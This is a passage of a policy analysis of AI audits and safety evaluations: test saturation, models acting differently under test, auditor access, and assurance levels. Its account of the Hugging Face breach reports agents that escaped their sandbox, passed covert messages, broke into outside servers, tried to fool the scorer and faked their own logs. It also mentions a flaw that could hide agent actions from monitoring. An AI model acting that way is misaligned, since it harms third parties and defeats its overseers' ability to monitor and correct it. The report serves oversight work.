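But some tests have no equivalent in everyday use. Few customers ask a model to attack a power grid, so auditors would have nothing to compare with a test of that ability. The auditors' everyday tasks may also contain clues that auditors miss but the model can detect. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied their method to incidents that companies had already described and took no new measurements, so nobody knows how well it works in a live audit. They also concede that developers could train models to do well on the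 audit without making them behave consistently elsewhere. Even so, a company could easily state in a system card which claims apply only to test conditions.

### How quickly tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. ARC-AGI-3 went most of the way to saturation in six months. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored under 1%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% even with the neutral software. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous abilities, but tests that do can become saturated in the same way. A saturated danger test still shows that a model has the ability, but not how far the ability extends beyond the test.

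Experts have also struggled to predict when tests will become too easy for new models. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made only a month earlier felt much too conservative. At the time of those forecasts, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May, METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

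Safety evaluations do have the advantage of speed. The Kenyan clinic trial took months, whereas testers can rerun an automatic test on each new version of a model within days, although writing harder tasks is slower.

### The safety field's replies

Safety researchers know about these problems and have several answers. The first is to look inside the model, which might reveal that it has recognised a test even when its output doesn't mention it. Anthropic's results are encouraging, but Bengio and colleagues warn that current methods for interpreting models rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Outsiders usually can't use these methods without the developer's help, which is why Vishwarupe and colleagues put behavioural evidence first.

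Researchers can also test for inability. If a dangerous plan needs five steps and a model can't do one of them, the plan fails whatever the model intends. A model that manages four steps 90% of the time and the fifth 1% of the time would complete the whole plan in fewer than one attempt in 100. Bengio and colleagues report that the models tested couldn't reliably get past the identity checks of cloud computing companies, which a model would need to do to copy itself onto other computers. Such evidence goes out of date when a better model appears, doesn't apply if a human accomplice can supply the missing step, and assumes that the model was trying to succeed during the test.

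Testing might keep up with the models if AI systems wrote and marked the tests themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI systems can run and mark tests with checkable answers, but these results suggest that they can't yet replace people where marking takes judgement. Models may improve, but testers would then have to decide whether to trust them.

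Finally, developers can leave a wider safety margin and add safeguards before a test shows that a model is dangerous. Several did so in 2025, when their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Treating uncertainty as a reason for caution is sensible when the harm could be catastrophic.

Deciding how wide the margin should be is harder. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart suggested, they grow eightfold in a year. A company that wanted a year's warning would have to act when its model reached an eighth of the dangerous level. But METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, using its usual method, ranged from 5 to 40 hours, also an eightfold difference. Uncertainty about one measurement could therefore use up the whole margin. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established process for checking, before a model's release,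 its developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

### Ethics tools and safety evaluations compared

Ethics tools work best for harms that people can notice or count, and safety evaluations for abilities that a program can check. Both have trouble with open-ended work such as medical advice or research, where marking takes as much skill as doing. They differ more on the other problems:

| Problem | Ethics governance tools | Frontier safety evaluations |
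|---|---|---|
| Too many uses | Model cards and impact assessments lose the purpose they were built around. An organisation can still test the one use it has in mind. | Testers can check for a dangerous ability without knowing the customers. They miss dangers that nobody thought to list. |
| Too hard to judge | Auditors can still count selections, and claimants can still correct facts. Reviewers struggle to judge advice that is better than their own. | A program can mark many tasks, however capable the model. People still have to rule on cheating and supply tasks that are long enough. |
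| Different behaviour under test | Audits that question a model directly are exposed. Counts of real decisions and patient outcomes are much less so. | Tests of tendencies are badly exposed, and tests of ability less so. A success still shows that the model can do the task. |
| Too fast | Cards, audits and trials go out of date when a supplier updates the model. Records of what a developer did stay true. | Testers can rerun automatic tests quickly. Models can outgrow a set of tasks within months. |

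## Can auditing the developer make up for not understanding the model?

Tests of a model can mislead, and a model's explanation of itself can be false. Evidence about the model's developer is more familiar, consisting of dated documents, computer logs and staff who can answer questions. Some people in both AI ethics and AI safety therefore want auditors to examine the developer as well as the model.

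To be accountable in this sense, a developer must state its commitments, keep records of whether it met them, let outsiders check those records, and face consequences for what they find. Suppose a company promises to complete a security review before every training run. An auditor compares the dates of the last 20 reviews with the computing logs and finds that three runs started before their reviews were finished. She doesn't need to know what the models can do, so her finding would hold even if they outperformed every human programmer.

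### What companies did after Gender Shades

The best-known early evidence that audits change companies is *Actionable Auditing* (2019), in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test. All three companies in the original audit had released new versions of their software within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women, in per cent:

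| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

By the second audit, the three companies named in the first had improved a lot, and two of them were far ahead of Amazon and Kairos, which the first hadn't named. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos before, though, so the study can't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. The second audit also used the same portraits, so a company could have prepared for them.

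The auditors didn't have to know why the software failed. They published an error rate that any customer could understand, for software already on sale, and the companies fixed it. Auditors would have a harder time getting the same result from a finding that customers can't interpret, such as a gap in a laboratory's internal monitoring, or one that they aren't free to publish.

### Audits that change nothing

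Researchers in AI ethics have criticised audits for years. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, law, government and consulting. It concluded that only some audits lead to accountability, such as a company redesigning or recalling a product, or a government restricting its use.

Birhane and colleagues divide auditors by whether they have a contract with the organisation they examine. Auditors with a contract can usually see more, but the organisation often chooses and pays them. Auditors without one can pick their own targets, but they struggle to get information and have little protection if a company retaliates.

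*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises a warning about "audit-washing", in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable when it isn't. The paper also gives an example of scrutiny that did have consequences. In 2023, Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok for misusing children's data, and it could impose a penalty whether or not TikTok agreed with the findings.

The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) objected that governments and companies were rapidly adopting audits as the main form of accountability while these concerns remained unresolved. The institute's Sarah Myers West has also complained that audits leave under-resourced outsiders to police companies worth billions, which she called "a fairly weak foundation".

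These objections apply however capable the AI system is. A weak auditor can fail to change even a company that makes smile detectors. But greater capability could worsen the imbalance between auditor and developer, since the developer of a frontier model has more to hide from competitors and employs many of the people who understand the model best.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes audits meant to meet some of these objections. Independent experts would use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. Homewood, one of the contributors, had earlier doubted, with Manheim, that oversight would work for many autonomous systems.

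The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one product and still give a false impression of the risk. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditors examine the best-known product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
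- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit.
- Each part is safe by itself, but the parts are dangerous together.
- The public product is secure, but thieves could steal the model from a poorly protected server and run it without any safeguards.

Auditors would also look at who makes decisions, how staff report problems, and what the company's computers are doing. If a company has 100,000 chips and its records account for the work of only 80,000, the auditors should ask what the rest are doing. The gap could mean poor bookkeeping or a model that nobody has told them about.

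The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit:

| Level | Length | What auditors get | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Ability to query several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Anything the company conceals; gaps between its documents and its practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to the models' internals, test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
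| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. When they wrote, AAL-1 was the only level in use, in early pilots. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though AAL-4 might be possible by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

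Like an audit card, an audit report would state the audit's assurance level, any limits on the auditors' access, and the conditions that would invalidate the report. If a company withheld information without a good reason, the auditors would count that against the company. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors.

The proposal also calls for a body to audit the auditors, based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The AI body would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who did it badly. This would help with audit-washing, because auditors who could lose their accreditation would have a reason to report findings their clients dislike, but it wouldn't help them understand things about a model that nobody understands.

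### How much access an auditor needs

Companies resist giving auditors access because it can expose trade secrets and private data. To measure how much that access helps, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, as a stand-in for computing power.

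They tried this on three tasks:

1. **Measuring a fairness gap.** The auditor estimates how far apart a classifier's average predictions are for two groups.
2. **Detecting manipulation.** The auditor asks about one case, and a dishonest developer may send back the model's answer to a different one. Someone checking a loan model might ask about a rejected applicant and receive the result for a very similar applicant whom the model approved.
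3. **Detecting lies.** The auditor reads a language model's reply and decides whether it is a lie.

More queries and more computing power improved estimates of the fairness gap much more than access to the model's internals did. Given a large enough auditor, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor can calculate the gap from the model's answers alone, so the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

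The results for detecting manipulation were the opposite. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by how often they rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 50%. Auditors who saw only yes or no answers scored about 50%, however many queries they made, because a substituted "yes" looks just like a real one. Access to the model's underlying score and its internal layers raised the average to nearly 70%, because it is harder for a developer to fake all the steps leading to an answer than the answer alone.

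The first internal layer that auditors saw gave nearly all the benefit of internal access for detecting lies, and deeper access added little. An auditor with that layer and 100 example replies scored 92%, slightly better than the 90% scored by an auditor with 3,000 examples and no internal access. An auditor with the layer and 3,000 examples scored 98%.

But researchers had instructed the models to tell these lies, and the auditors had trained on the same kind. On other kinds of lie, the average score with the fullest access and most data fell from 99% to 67%. For one kind, in which a model under pressure changed its usual answer, the score was close to that of guessing. Extra access sometimes made the results worse, probably because the auditors had learned the training lies too closely.

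The first two tasks used tiny classifiers that the researchers had built, and the main results show the best of 64 attempts, so real auditors may do worse. Still, the pattern suggests that an auditor checking for discrimination could give up access to the model's internals in return for many more queries. An auditor who suspects the company of cheating can't make that trade, and a cheating company has the strongest reason to refuse access to the internals.

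### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test called ExploitGym and attacked Hugging Face. Each agent's task was to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could reach a shared store of software packages. They used it to leave messages for each other and to get onto the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

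They had already worked out how to generate the secret codes, so they weren't mainly looking for the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The timeline shows how long OpenAI took to recognise what was happening:

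| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the package store; staff later rebuild it, which deletes the messages |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests create another message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords that users had exposed online, then break into its servers |
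| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Forlini (2026) reports the approach on 17 July in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the crash in early July didn't know about the message board.

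An audit of OpenAI's products could easily have missed the danger, which came mainly from a research model that the company never meant to release. An audit of the whole company could have found that one team's warning hadn't reached another. The auditors would have needed to read incident records and interview staff, but not to predict what the agents would do.

### Three investigators, six days

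*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of an investigation that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to carry out. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, and OpenAI did not pay them. They could answer seven agreed questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They could not address whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether it had investigated the attack properly, or whether its planned fixes would work.

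The investigation examined the agents' behaviour during one week in detail but barely covered the company's conduct. Someone trying to hold OpenAI to account would mostly have wanted answers to the questions it excluded.

The investigators couldn't question the research model that led the attack. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unedited transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and they praised its cooperation. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

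That was far more than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If the average were only one million tokens, a person would need about 50 hours to read one transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. They estimate that the computing cost about $400,000, as much as some entire AAL-1 audits would. They found errors in the agents' analysis and expect that they missed others. They also couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Even when auditors examine a company rather than a model, there can be so much evidence that they have to trust an AI system's account of it.

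### What the law requires

No law written for such cases covered the attack or the investigation. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines these incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI had no duty to report the attack because it began during an evaluation and hurt nobody.

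New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates the safety practices of large frontier developers. Two California bills from 2025 concerned auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve independent bodies to assess AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits of frontier developers. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack. Existing audit laws mostly cover other things, such as automated hiring in New York City and large online platforms in the EU.

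The EU has the strongest powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, without first agreeing on the questions with the developer. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

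American developers have made voluntary promises instead. In late September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump has called "morally binding". The accord includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that the one-page document doesn't specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews.

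### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The companies mainly propose to do this through embedded evaluation, in which outside experts work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's. They could watch training, talk to staff and find out how the company reached its decisions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

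In October, however, Reuters reported that both companies had been privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major cuts.

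Secrecy and accountability conflict because how a company trained a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best explanation of why the model misbehaves. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter demanding independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Two arrangements that became public later that month show how much the terms can differ. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have offices at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

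The other was a pilot at OpenAI in July and August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't say what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked.

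The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a company has missed, but it does little to show that they can tell whether the company dealt with them. METR's access at Anthropic is better for checking this, but most other evaluators don't get it. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish.

Anthropic also chooses the evaluators. The first one it named was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, although the evaluators' letter opposed significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic will pay for the work and can end the arrangement, because nothing obliges it to have evaluators.

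### When the company's own staff can't tell

Even if all these problems were solved and independent auditors had full access to an honest company, they would still be limited by what anyone understands about the model. Brundage and colleagues list "unknown weaknesses in state-of-the-art alignment techniques" among the problems that even an AAL-3 audit could miss. Auditors could confirm every piece of evidence in a safety case and still accept a mistaken assumption behind it.

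Drug regulation similarly relies on inspections to check that a factory follows the approved recipe, and on trials for evidence that the drug is safe. If nobody knew how to run the trials, inspections could show only that the factory made every pill the same way.

Institutional records are also less independent of the model than they seem. The auditor who compared review dates with computing logs assumed the logs were accurate. In the Hugging Face attack, agents learned to fake entries in the record of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found fakes in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Audits of a company therefore remain reliable with a more capable model only while the model can't alter what the auditors read. The tamper-evident logs in AAL-4 are meant to ensure this, but AAL-4 was infeasible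 in January.

Auditors can still establish that the staff don't know whether a model is safe. They can ask for the company's evidence, find none that would distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only during tests, and report whether the company went ahead anyway. This finding would be useful if a rule barred developers from proceeding without such evidence and someone outside the company could enforce it. Otherwise, the company can accept the finding and still proceed.

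Such a rule would need safeguards that work between audits. The agents found the Hugging Face passwords on the morning of 10 July and were running their own commands on its servers by the following afternoon. An auditor could have checked beforehand whether OpenAI had an alarm for this, whether it worked in a drill, and who had the authority to stop the test. Once the agents had started, only someone responding to the alarm could have stopped them.
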